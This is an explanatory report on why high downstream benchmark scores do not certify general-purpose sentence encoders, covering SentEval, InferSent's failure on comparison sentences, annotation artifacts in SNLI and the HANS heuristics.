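# Why a high downstream score does not certify a general-purpose sentence encoder

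## Sentence encoders and the two ways of judging them

A sentence encoder is a model that maps a sentence of any length to a fixed-length vector of numbers, called the sentence's embedding. An encoder with 4,800-number embeddings produces 4,800 numbers whether the sentence is a two-word reply or a long contract clause. Because the length is fixed, other programs can sort, compare or classify sentences by doing arithmetic on the embeddings, without processing the text.

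People want one encoder that serves many tasks mainly because labelled data is scarce. A firm that wants to route customer complaints may have a few thousand labelled examples, too few to train a large model from scratch but enough to train a small classifier on top of good embeddings. By the mid-2010s, this approach had already worked with word vectors, which represent single words the way embeddings represent sentences. It had also worked in computer vision, where researchers trained a network once on the ImageNet photo collection and reused its image features for other tasks.

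Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) introduced an early general-purpose sentence encoder and a way to test it in *Skip-Thought Vectors*. They trained a network on 74 million sentences from 11,038 novels to produce the sentences before and after a given sentence. They then froze the encoder's weights and trained only simple classifiers on its output for eight tasks it had not been trained on, including judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. Conneau and Kiela (2018) turned this procedure into a public toolkit in *SentEval*. Potash (2019) described SentEval as the default method in the field in *The Effect of Downstream Classification Tasks for Evaluating Sentence Embeddings*.

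### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI), also called entailment, is one of the tasks in SentEval. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives the example premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". This premise entails "A woman is on the phone", contradicts "A woman is sleeping", and is neutral towards "A woman is walking her dog", which may or may not be true.

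The standard is looser than logical entailment. Guidelines for an early dataset told annotators to accept a hypothesis that was very probable, even if not certain. For the Stanford dataset SNLI, which holds about 570,000 pairs, crowd workers received a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Its successor, MultiNLI, applies the same method to other kinds of text. Researchers use these pairs both to test encoders and to train them. For example, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained the encoder InferSent on such pairs in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*.

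### The SentEval protocol

SentEval runs a frozen encoder on a dataset of labelled sentences to get an embedding for each one, and uses only the embeddings from then on, not the text. For tasks on single sentences, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the embedding itself is the classifier's input.

For tasks on sentence pairs, SentEval takes the two embeddings, u and v, and concatenates their absolute difference |u − v| and their elementwise product u ⊙ v. For u = (2, 0, 1) and v = (2, 3, −1), the difference is (0, 3, 2) and the product is (4, 0, −1), so the classifier receives (0, 3, 2, 4, 0, −1). Kiros and colleagues had used the same two features. These features give the classifier a direct comparison of u and v. A linear classifier that receives only u and v side by side adds a score for u to a separate score for v, which cannot capture whether the two vectors agree.

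However, both features stay the same when u and v are swapped, but entailment depends on the order. The long sentence about the woman and the dog entails the short one, while the short one is neutral towards the long one. A classifier with only the difference and the product would have to give both orderings the same label. For NLI, Conneau and Kiela therefore list a longer input that also contains u and v.

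On this input SentEval trains a logistic regression. For an input x and K possible labels, it learns a weight vector w and an offset b for each label and sets the probability of label k to

P(k | x) = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x + b_j),

then predicts the label with the highest probability. Kiros and colleagues gave two reasons for so plain a classifier. It tests the vectors fairly directly, since a linear rule can do little of the work by itself, and other people can easily reproduce it. Conneau and Kiela fixed the optimiser, the batch size and the stopping rule as well, and left only the penalty on large weights to tune on held-out data. Many of the datasets are small (the product-review set has about 4,000 sentences), and small changes in the set-up had made results from different papers hard to compare.

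The final step is to count. SentEval reports accuracy, the share of test sentences or pairs that receive the right label.

### What a score establishes

An accuracy of 90% means that a classifier of the chosen kind, trained on the encoder's embeddings of one dataset, makes about one error in ten on new examples from that dataset. The score depends on the encoder, the type of classifier and the dataset. The claim that the encoder is good in general also covers other tasks, so it needs further argument.

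As an extreme case, suppose an encoder maps every positive film review to (1, 0) and every negative one to (0, 1). Logistic regression on these vectors classifies sentiment with 100% accuracy. But all positive reviews have the same embedding, so no program could recover from it which film a review was about, how long it was or whether it contained a negation.

Potash ran a version of this experiment. Instead of using an encoder, he wrote the vectors by hand, with a few entries marking the sentence's label and the rest filled with random zeros and ones. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of his 40-number vectors with two results that Conneau and Kiela report, one for Skip-Thought and one for a bag-of-words baseline, which averages a sentence's word vectors and ignores word order.

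| Task | Labels | Averaged word vectors | Skip-Thought | 40 numbers, label included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (MR) | 2 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 2 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 99.9 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 2 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 2 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 83.0 | 88.4 | 100 |

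A low score can also come from the classifier and the amount of data, even when the embedding holds the information. When he lengthened the vectors to 40,000 numbers, half of them ones, accuracy on question types fell to 30.6%, although the vectors still contained the label. With only about 6,000 questions to learn from, the logistic regression could not separate it from the noise. On SST-2, which has 70,000 examples, accuracy stayed at 99.95%.

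No real encoder receives the labels, but an encoder trained on sentiment data learns to separate positive from negative sentences, and nothing in that training rewards it for keeping other information in the sentences. Its score on the sentiment task cannot show how much of that information it loses, so this has to be tested separately.

A better objection is that SentEval has many tasks, and a vector holding one task's label fails on the others. Breadth does help. But the seven single-sentence classification tasks in SentEval have 21 labels between them, so a vector of 21 numbers, one per label, would get full marks on all seven and still be useless for an eighth. Potash takes this to its limit. Imagine a table U with a row for every sentence and a column for every label of every classification task, with a 1 where the label applies and a 0 elsewhere. Judged by downstream classification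 alone, a row of U is the perfect embedding. Real embeddings have far fewer entries than U would have columns, so the best they can do is approximate it. By a theorem of Eckart and Young, the smallest possible error for an approximation with r dimensions is

√(σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_m),

where the σ are the singular values of U in descending order, which measure how much of the table each independent pattern accounts for. With r dimensions, then, an encoder loses whatever lies beyond the r strongest patterns. A benchmark contains only some of U's columns, and an encoder can lose patterns that matter only to the missing columns without losing a point.

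An encoder that outputs only the label is possible when the task is to classify single sentences. In NLI the label belongs to a pair of sentences, so an encoder that takes one sentence at a time cannot output it. A high NLI score that is not evidence of a general-purpose encoder must therefore arise in another way, such as through cues in the hypothesis that happen to predict the label.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

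SentEval's classification scores come from extrinsic evaluation, which judges embeddings by their results on downstream tasks. Intrinsic evaluation judges the vectors themselves, either by the distances between them or with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one simple property, such as verb tense, from a frozen embedding. Poliak traces this distinction, which is older than embeddings, to the 1990s, in particular to a 1996 textbook by Sparck Jones and Galliers, and illustrates it with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Checking the parser's output against correct analyses is intrinsic evaluation, while measuring how much it improves a question-answering system is extrinsic.

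The main distance-based test of sentence embeddings is semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate pairs of sentences for closeness of meaning, usually from 0 to 5. For example, "Liquid ammonia leak kills 15 in Shanghai" and a version with "at least 15" received 4.6. The encoder embeds both sentences, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the predicted similarity. The score is the correlation between these cosines and the human ratings over all pairs. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, describes STS in much the same way.

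Authors disagree about whether STS is intrinsic or downstream. Conneau and Kiela's introduction gives human similarity ratings as an example of intrinsic evaluation, but their toolkit runs STS alongside its other transfer tasks. Potash and *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) both classify it as a downstream task, while *Just Rank* (2022) treats it as intrinsic and contrasts it with downstream classification. NLI also appears in both categories. Poliak counts SentEval, which includes NLI, as extrinsic because it uses embeddings as features for an external task, but he counts FraCaS, a set of about 350 inference problems that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, as intrinsic. This report treats STS as intrinsic because its score comes directly from the distances between the vectors, without a classifier.

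### The earlier dispute over word vectors

Researchers had already argued over the two approaches for word vectors. The usual intrinsic test was word similarity. In the dataset WordSim-353, for example, people rated *money* and *cash* 9.15 out of 10 and *stock* and *jaguar* 0.92. A researcher ranks the pairs once by the cosine of their word vectors and once by the human ratings, then computes Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The test takes little compute and no training.

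*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) lists several problems with judging word vectors by word similarity. Raters confuse similarity with association, so *cup* and *coffee* got a higher rating than *car* and *train*. The datasets are small, averaging about 780 pairs, and have no separate tuning set, so anyone who adjusts vectors to raise the score is fitting them to the test data. Papers seldom checked whether the difference between two sets of vectors was statistically significant. Earlier studies had also found no strong correlation between word-similarity scores and results on tasks such as parsing or text classification.

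Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, measured that last problem. They trained nine sets of word vectors on 3.8 billion words of text, varying only the window from 1 to 30. The window is the number of neighbouring words on each side used in training. They tested each set on word similarity and, with the vectors frozen, as input to a small network for three tagging tasks: parts of speech, short phrases, and names. As the window grew from 1 to 25, the WordSim-353 correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.70, while part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6%. On six of the eight similarity datasets, the ranking of the nine sets correlated negatively with their ranking on each of the three tagging tasks, in one case at −0.98. The clear exception was SimLex-999, whose makers deliberately separated similarity from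 association. Its correlations ran from 0.85 to 1.00.

Chiu and colleagues' explanation seems plausible. Wide windows give similar vectors to words that share a topic, such as *rain* and *storm*, and most similarity datasets rate such pairs highly. Tagging depends more on a word's grammatical role, which narrow windows capture better. But the nine sets of vectors differ only in window size, so their correlations amount to two opposite trends as the window widens.

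The results are less consistent when the vectors are more varied. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) compared 21 models of several types. Word-similarity scores correlated positively, between 0.25 and 0.76, with performance on three tasks that depend on meaning. Correlations with grammatical tasks varied more. WordSim-353 correlated at 0.68 with parsing but −0.38 with part-of-speech tagging. SimLex-999, which correlated almost perfectly with tagging in the other experiment, correlated at only 0.20 here. Whether an intrinsic test predicts usefulness seems to depend on the task and on which models are compared.

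Sentence embeddings have the same problem. *Just Rank* compared 67 sentence-embedding models and found rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.45 between scores on the 2012 STS data and accuracy on eight classification tasks. In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025), STS scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with how well the embeddings worked for estimating the quality of machine translation systems.

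This strengthens an already good case for extrinsic testing. Tsvetkov and colleagues argued that an intrinsic test has little value except as a stand-in for the downstream task, since nobody wants vectors for their own sake. Faruqui and colleagues recommended comparing word vectors on downstream tasks until somebody finds a better intrinsic test. They knew that different tasks would rank the vectors differently but did not think this much of a problem, because different vectors hold different information and a user needs the kind that suits the job. By that standard, even the label-only encoder would be ideal for a firm that will only ever sort reviews into positive and negative.

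SentEval's setting differs from that firm's, though. Poliak quotes a definition in which an extrinsic evaluation measures what a component contributes to a complete application, often with a person involved, and adds that academic laboratories can seldom afford this. Nobody runs a logistic regression on 11,000 film-review sentences as an application. It stands in for the many possible uses of an encoder, much as word similarity stood in for tagging and parsing, and how well it does so also has to be measured.

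## An entailment-trained encoder that fails on simple comparisons

In 2017 Conneau and colleagues trained a sentence encoder, InferSent, on entailment alone. It did well on a broad set of downstream tasks, and they concluded that entailment data teaches a network universally useful sentence representations. A year later a group at Harvard and Stanford tested InferSent on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". It did about as well as a program that gives the same answer for every pair.

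### How InferSent encodes a sentence

InferSent starts from GloVe vectors, ready-made word vectors of 300 numbers each, which stay fixed during training. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the words one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at every word. Its state at the fourth word therefore depends on the first four words. InferSent runs two LSTMs over each sentence, one from left to right and one from right to left, and at word t it joins their states f_t and b_t into a single vector of 4,096 numbers:

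h_t = [f_t, b_t].

An eight-word sentence now has eight such vectors. Max pooling reduces them to one embedding u by keeping the largest value in each position i:

u_i = max_t h_{t,i}.

For example, max pooling turns the vectors (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) into (0.7, 0.9). It ignores the order of the vectors, so word order affects the embedding only through the hidden states. Swapping "man" and "woman" changes those states, but whether the change helps a classifier depends on what the network learned in training.

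During training, the same encoder turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units takes u, v, |u − v| and u ⊙ v and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Training updates both this classifier and the encoder to reduce the classification errors. Conneau and colleagues then froze the encoder and tested it on other tasks. They left out networks that directly match words between the two sentences, because such networks do not produce an embedding for a sentence on its own.

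### The transfer claim

Conneau and colleagues trained seven kinds of encoder on SNLI and compared them on transfer tasks. The bidirectional LSTM with max pooling scored highest on both the SNLI test set (84.5%) and the transfer tasks (85.2% on average). It also beat the best Skip-Thought encoder on five of six single-sentence classification tasks, by at most 1.5 percentage points, but lost by 1.6 points on the sixth, telling subjective from objective sentences.

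The gains were larger on sentence pairs. On SICK, a separate entailment dataset, InferSent reached 86.3%, compared with 79.5% for Skip-Thought. On the 2014 STS data, its correlation with human ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.44. InferSent also trained in less than a day on one GPU, while Skip-Thought had needed a month and about a hundred times as much text.

The choice of training task also seemed to matter. An encoder from an English–French translation system scored 64.7% on film reviews, while InferSent scored 79.9%. Conneau and colleagues suggested that entailment forces a network to encode what a sentence means, because it needs the meaning to judge how two sentences relate. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Sentence Representations* (2023), supervised encoders from 2019 onwards still learned mainly from NLI data.

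One result in the 2017 paper fits the claim less well. An encoder with an attention mechanism, which gives some words more weight than others, scored 82.5% on SNLI, while a bidirectional LSTM that averaged its hidden states scored 78.2%. The order reversed on the transfer tasks, where the attention encoder scored 82.1% and the LSTM 83.1%. Conneau and colleagues suspected that some networks adapt too closely to the biases of the training data, but they did not investigate which biases.

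### A test that words alone cannot solve

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, set out to build a test that no model could pass without using word order. They extended the work in *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019). Their Comparisons dataset fills simple templates with words from SNLI, so that a failure cannot come from unfamiliar vocabulary. It has three types of item, with 14,670 sentence pairs each. For the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypotheses are:

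| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman |
| More-less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man |

The two hypotheses in each row contain exactly the same words. A bag-of-words encoder therefore gives both the same embedding v. The premise has the same embedding u in both cases. Any classifier f therefore gives

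f(u, v_entailment) = f(u, v_contradiction),

while the correct labels differ. If it answers "entailment" or "contradiction" it gets one of the two right, and if it answers "neutral" it gets neither. Its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The argument holds for every model that ignores word order, however good its word vectors or its classifier.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained their own copy of InferSent on SNLI by the original procedure, along with a bag-of-words baseline, and ran both on the new pairs. Accuracies are in per cent:

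| Test | Averaged word vectors | InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 53.99 | 84.84 |
| Comparisons: same | 50.0 | 50.37 |
| Comparisons: more-less | 30.24 | 50.35 |
| Comparisons: not | 48.98 | 45.24 |

InferSent can represent word order, yet it does not get meaningfully past the limit for models that cannot.

The more-less row also shows that beating a bag-of-words baseline doesn't prove that an encoder captures relations between words, though researchers often took it as proof. InferSent beat the baseline by 20 points, but a model could reach 50% on these items from words alone. The baseline fell short of that because it answered "neutral" on about 40% of them, which is always wrong here. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, averaging loses some information about the words themselves as well as their order, so an encoder can beat the baseline just by keeping more information about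 the words.

### Three shortcuts

InferSent's two scores of just over 50% come from opposite behaviour. It labelled almost every "same" item an entailment and almost every "more-less" item a contradiction. Each type is split evenly between the two labels, so both habits give about 50%. InferSent also leaned towards contradiction on the "not" type.

From these patterns Dasgupta and colleagues inferred three heuristics, or shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in a dataset without being what the task is about:

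- **Overlap:** if the two sentences share most of their words, the answer is not contradiction.
- **Antonyms:** if one sentence has a word opposite in meaning to a word in the other, the answer is contradiction.
- **Negation:** if the sentences differ by a word such as "not", the answer is contradiction.

They then checked whether SNLI rewards these habits. The table gives the share of SNLI pairs, in per cent, with each label.

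| SNLI pairs | Contradiction | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| The 10,000 with the highest word overlap | 24.8 | 39.5 |
| The 1,000 with the highest word overlap | 8.5 | 50.8 |
| With an antonym pair | 61.2 | 18.0 |
| With a negation | 58.4 | 20.0 |

The way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses probably explains much of this. An easy way to contradict a caption is to describe a different scene. One worker contradicted "Several people are trying to climb a ladder in a tree" with "People are watching a ball game", which shares almost no words with it. Another easy way is to change one detail, such as the color of a t-shirt from white to black.

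The statistics show that InferSent could have learned these cues from SNLI, but they do not explain its score of 84.84% on that dataset, since only 12.2% of contradictions contain an antonym pair and 3.3% a negation. For the same type, high overlap is stronger evidence against contradiction than for entailment, because 40.7% of the 1,000 highest-overlap pairs are neutral.

The two sentences in each Comparisons item share nearly all their words, so the most relevant SNLI pairs are those with high overlap, but these provide less evidence. The percentages imply that only about 50 of the 10,000 highest-overlap pairs contain a negation, although 60% of those are contradictions.

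The published antonym figures for this subset are inconsistent. Dasgupta and colleagues report that 43.5% of its contradictions contain an antonym pair, against 8.7% of its entailments. With the label shares in the table, that makes about 1,080 contradictions and 340 entailments with antonyms. Yet they also report that only 28.9% of the antonym pairs are contradictions and 34.3% are entailments. They attribute this to the low number of contradictions in the subset, but the calculation already accounts for that, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The antonym shortcut is well supported in SNLI as a whole, but it remains uncertain in this subset, which most resembles the test.

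A separate test suggests that the antonym cue does not cover antonyms in general. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, took sentences from MultiNLI and replaced one word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Nearly all such pairs are contradictions, so a general antonym rule would get nearly all of them right. A version of InferSent trained on MultiNLI got 14.4% of them right, compared with 70.3% on MultiNLI itself. It and the other encoders mostly answered "entailment", apparently because the sentences shared so many words.

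More likely, the networks learn particular word pairs. Naik and colleagues found that, of the antonym pairs their best and worst systems on this test both got right, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs both got wrong. They also noticed that crowd workers often used "more than" and "less than" to write contradictions, and that the systems tended to label entailments with these phrases as contradictions. InferSent's answers on the more-less type could come from the words "more" and "less" alone.

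InferSent was somewhat sensitive to word order. On the "not" type, it predicted "entailment" more often for true contradictions than for true entailments, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Only the contradictions keep the premise's word order, so InferSent seems to have treated matching order as a sign of entailment. In these items matching order indicates contradiction, which helps to explain why InferSent scored below 50%.

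### The same SNLI score with and without the rule

The failure may come from shortcuts in the training data, or this kind of network may be unable to represent the comparison rule at all. To find out which, Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent on about 40,000 comparison pairs, 7% of the size of the SNLI training set, and tested it on 2,000 unseen pairs. They did this in two ways.

| Training | SNLI test | Comparisons test |
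|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 84.84 | 45.36 |
| SNLI first, then comparisons only | 56.37 | 99.8 |
| SNLI and comparisons mixed, from scratch | 84.96 | 99.55 or 100 |

(For the mixed training they give 99.55% in the text and 100% in the table.)

After the mixed training, the network applied the rule to new combinations of words and did as well on SNLI as before, so it was not too limited to learn the rule. This supports the view that the original InferSent relied on shortcuts because they were enough for its training data.

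The SNLI-only encoder and the one with mixed training have the same architecture and embedding length, and their SNLI accuracies differ by 0.12 points. But the SNLI-only encoder fails on the comparison rule, while the other applies it almost without error. An encoder can therefore score 85% on SNLI whether or not it has learned the rule.

The results of training on comparisons alone need more careful interpretation. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) explains how to interpret the results of giving a trained model some extra training on a difficult test set. If the model then succeeds, the original data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, the model itself is probably at fault. If its score on the original data drops, the two datasets may conflict, for example because a cue predicts the label in only one of them.

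InferSent's comparison score rose to 99.8% while its SNLI score fell by 28 points, so it fits both the first and the last description. The mixed training shows that one network can do well on both datasets, so the loss probably came from continuing to train without any SNLI examples. The way the extra training is done also matters. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) gave BERT, a large network pre-trained on ordinary text, extra training on logic and grammar problems alone, and chose the settings that gave the best average of old and new scores. BERT went from below 50% to 98% on the logic problems and lost only 1.3 points on MultiNLI.

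### How far the learned rule reaches

A score near 100% on the Comparisons test does not show that the retrained encoder understands comparisons in general. The dataset has no neutral pairs, and two yes-or-no questions settle every item:

1. Does the hypothesis swap the man and the woman?
2. Does it change the comparison, by replacing "more" with "less" or adding "not"?

If the answers match, the pair is an entailment; otherwise it is a contradiction. A network can label every pair correctly by answering these two questions, without representing degrees of cheerfulness. If the hypothesis compared the woman with a third person, the right label would be "neutral", and the network would have no basis for an answer.

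Dasgupta and colleagues tested how well the rule carried over to words that had never occurred in the compared positions. The retrained encoder scored 82.0% with nouns absent from all the training data, 83.2% with random vectors in place of words, and 84.9% with longer phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us". The original InferSent scored about 48% on the new nouns and the random vectors. The rule transfers, but the retrained encoder still makes roughly one error in six.

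Accuracy fell to 49.3% when adjectives from SNLI filled the noun positions, as in "The punctual is more cheerful than the man". Dasgupta and colleagues compare this to people, who also do not apply a rule to words of the wrong kind. That comparison may be too generous, because the encoder handled random vectors, which aren't marked as nouns either. Words it had seen in a different role seem to have caused more trouble than words it had never seen.

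Their last experiment supports the same conclusion. They made 920 noun phrases and included half of them in both same and more-less pairs during training. They varied the other half's exposure in training, then tested those phrases in new pairs. These encoders received extra training only on comparisons, without SNLI.

| Where the second half appeared in training | Accuracy on more-less pairs | Accuracy on same pairs |
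|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.72 | 95.78 |
| Only in more-less pairs | 99.7 | 67.71 |
| Only in same pairs | 61.16 | 99.96 |

Entirely new phrases caused few errors, but phrases that the encoder had met in only one type of pair caused many errors in the other type, 28 to 35 points more than new ones. A swap signals contradiction in same pairs but entailment in more-less pairs. If a phrase occurs only in more-less pairs, the network can therefore use it to choose a response without checking for "less". Dasgupta and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is right, the phrase itself is a new shortcut.

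This limits retraining as a general remedy. Words occur unevenly in real text, so the training data might need to include every phrase in every construction to prevent such errors. Naik and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they added the phrase "and false is not true", which doesn't change the answer, to copies of the training sentences. A bidirectional LSTM trained on the result learned to handle the phrase and scored 68.9% when it appeared at test time. Accuracy fell to 49.0% when the test phrase was "and green is not red" instead.

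Dasgupta and colleagues also left open whether the added comparisons help on other tasks that depend on how words combine. The retrained encoder is better on this construction, but we can't infer that it is a better general-purpose encoder.

### Other constructions and other networks

The Comparisons test evaluates the encoder and the SNLI classifier together. The embedding might record who is more cheerful even if the classifier fails to use that information. A probe on the frozen encoder can check whether the embedding contains it. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) built such a probe for a different construction, described in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*.

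In one test, a classifier received a sentence's embedding, a noun and a verb, and had to decide whether the noun names the one performing the verb's action. For "professor" and "help", the answer is yes for both "The professor helped the student" and "The student was helped by the professor". Some noun–verb combinations appeared only in the test set, and a bag-of-words model, which should perform at chance, was used to check for hidden cues. InferSent's embeddings also performed at chance, so its weakness with who does what to whom is not just a matter of its SNLI classifier or of the word "more". The embeddings did well on a second task, deciding which of two verbs in a sentence is negated, so the weakness does not extend to everything that depends on word order.

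Other kinds of network gave mixed results. Richardson and colleagues' comparison problems are harder, with chains of several people and neutral items, such as a premise that John is taller than both Gordon and Erik and a hypothesis that Erik is taller than Gordon. BERT learned them with little drop in its MultiNLI score. Two older networks, one of which ignores word order, lost much more accuracy on their original benchmark. None of these models is a sentence encoder in the sense used here, since they all compare the words of the two sentences directly. Still, their results show that InferSent may have learned comparisons without losing accuracy elsewhere partly because its templates were so simple.

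All the Comparisons pairs also share nearly all their words, so the test cannot separate trouble with comparisons from trouble with high word overlap. Failing to control for overlap can reverse a conclusion. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a study of embeddings in AI agent systems, all 180 comparisons seemed to show that reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than faithfully rewording it. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the rewordings kept very few. When overlap was balanced, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

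Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, objected that the Comparisons sentences were artificial and used only "more" and "less". They took their own comparisons from MultiNLI, such as "Today there are more than 300,000" paired with "Today there are not less than 300,000", and had human annotators label them. This comparison test was one of nine tests of small grammatical words, which they used to compare seven training tasks with the same encoder architecture. Training on NLI helped with negation, but predicting the next word in ordinary text gave the best average result, and no training task came first on all nine tests.

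## Entailment classifiers with equal scores and different rules

On SNLI, a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Two groups found this independently in 2018 by training classifiers without the premises.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained an InferSent-style encoder with a classifier that received only the hypothesis embedding. The table compares their percentage accuracies with the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. MultiNLI has a matched evaluation set, with the same kinds of text as its training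 data, and a mismatched set, with other kinds.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText | InferSent-type encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The full InferSent scored 84.5% on SNLI, only about 15 points more than a model that saw the hypothesis without the premise. An encoder could get two thirds of SNLI right with embeddings that capture little more than a few words that predict the label.

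Gururangan and colleagues looked for those words with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))].

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 80% of those with the word "nobody" are, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.8 / 0.33, or about 2.4. In SNLI, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and added details such as "tall" or "sad" with neutral. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, since sleeping rules out almost any other activity in a photo. "Cat" is too, probably because so many captions describe dogs.

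Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues. Length is another cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

Annotators had to write three hypotheses for every caption, which gave them reason to use shortcuts, and the instructions may have suggested some of these. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral.

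The cues were weaker in datasets where annotators only judged ready-made pairs. Poliak and colleagues beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets, but did not beat it on three of the five judged ones. One of those three is SICK, so cues in the hypothesis probably do not explain InferSent's lead of almost seven points over Skip-Thought on that dataset. Cues in the pair might still explain it, since Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which word overlap and negation predicted SICK labels well.

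Gururangan and colleagues tested how far ordinary models depend on hypothesis cues by splitting each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. Three strong models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 69% to 73% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, they scored 85% to 88% on the easy part and 56% to 64% on the hard part. The gap supports the paper's conclusion that the models rely heavily on the cues, but a model that used only fastText's cues would get none of the hard pairs right, so these models must also have been using the premise.

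Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem, because if a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

### HANS and its three heuristics

Word overlap, one of InferSent's shortcuts, is a cue that involves both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier could learn from this to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a dataset called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for this rule and two narrower versions of it:

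- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

After BERT was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, meaning that all of its pre-trained weights were trained further on that task, it scored 84% on MultiNLI. For each heuristic, the table shows a pair on which it fails, the numbers of MultiNLI training pairs that support and contradict it, and BERT's accuracy on HANS, in per cent.

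| Heuristic | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails | Training pairs for / against | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98 | 16 |

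HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of thirty templates, ten per heuristic. Each heuristic gives the right answer on five of its templates and the wrong answer on the other five. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 100% on one half, 0% on the other, and 50% overall. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. An answer of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

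McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for a model's failure. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of each verb, so that a model could not reject a swapped sentence as absurd. They used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project got 97% right. Crowd workers got 76%, but their errors were split almost equally between the two halves of the test set, while BERT's were almost all in one half. On the simplest pairs, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT scored 0%.

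The training data contains little evidence against the overlap rule. The rule is right for 89% of the training pairs that meet its condition, and 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A second shortcut, answering "contradiction" in such cases, would account for those.

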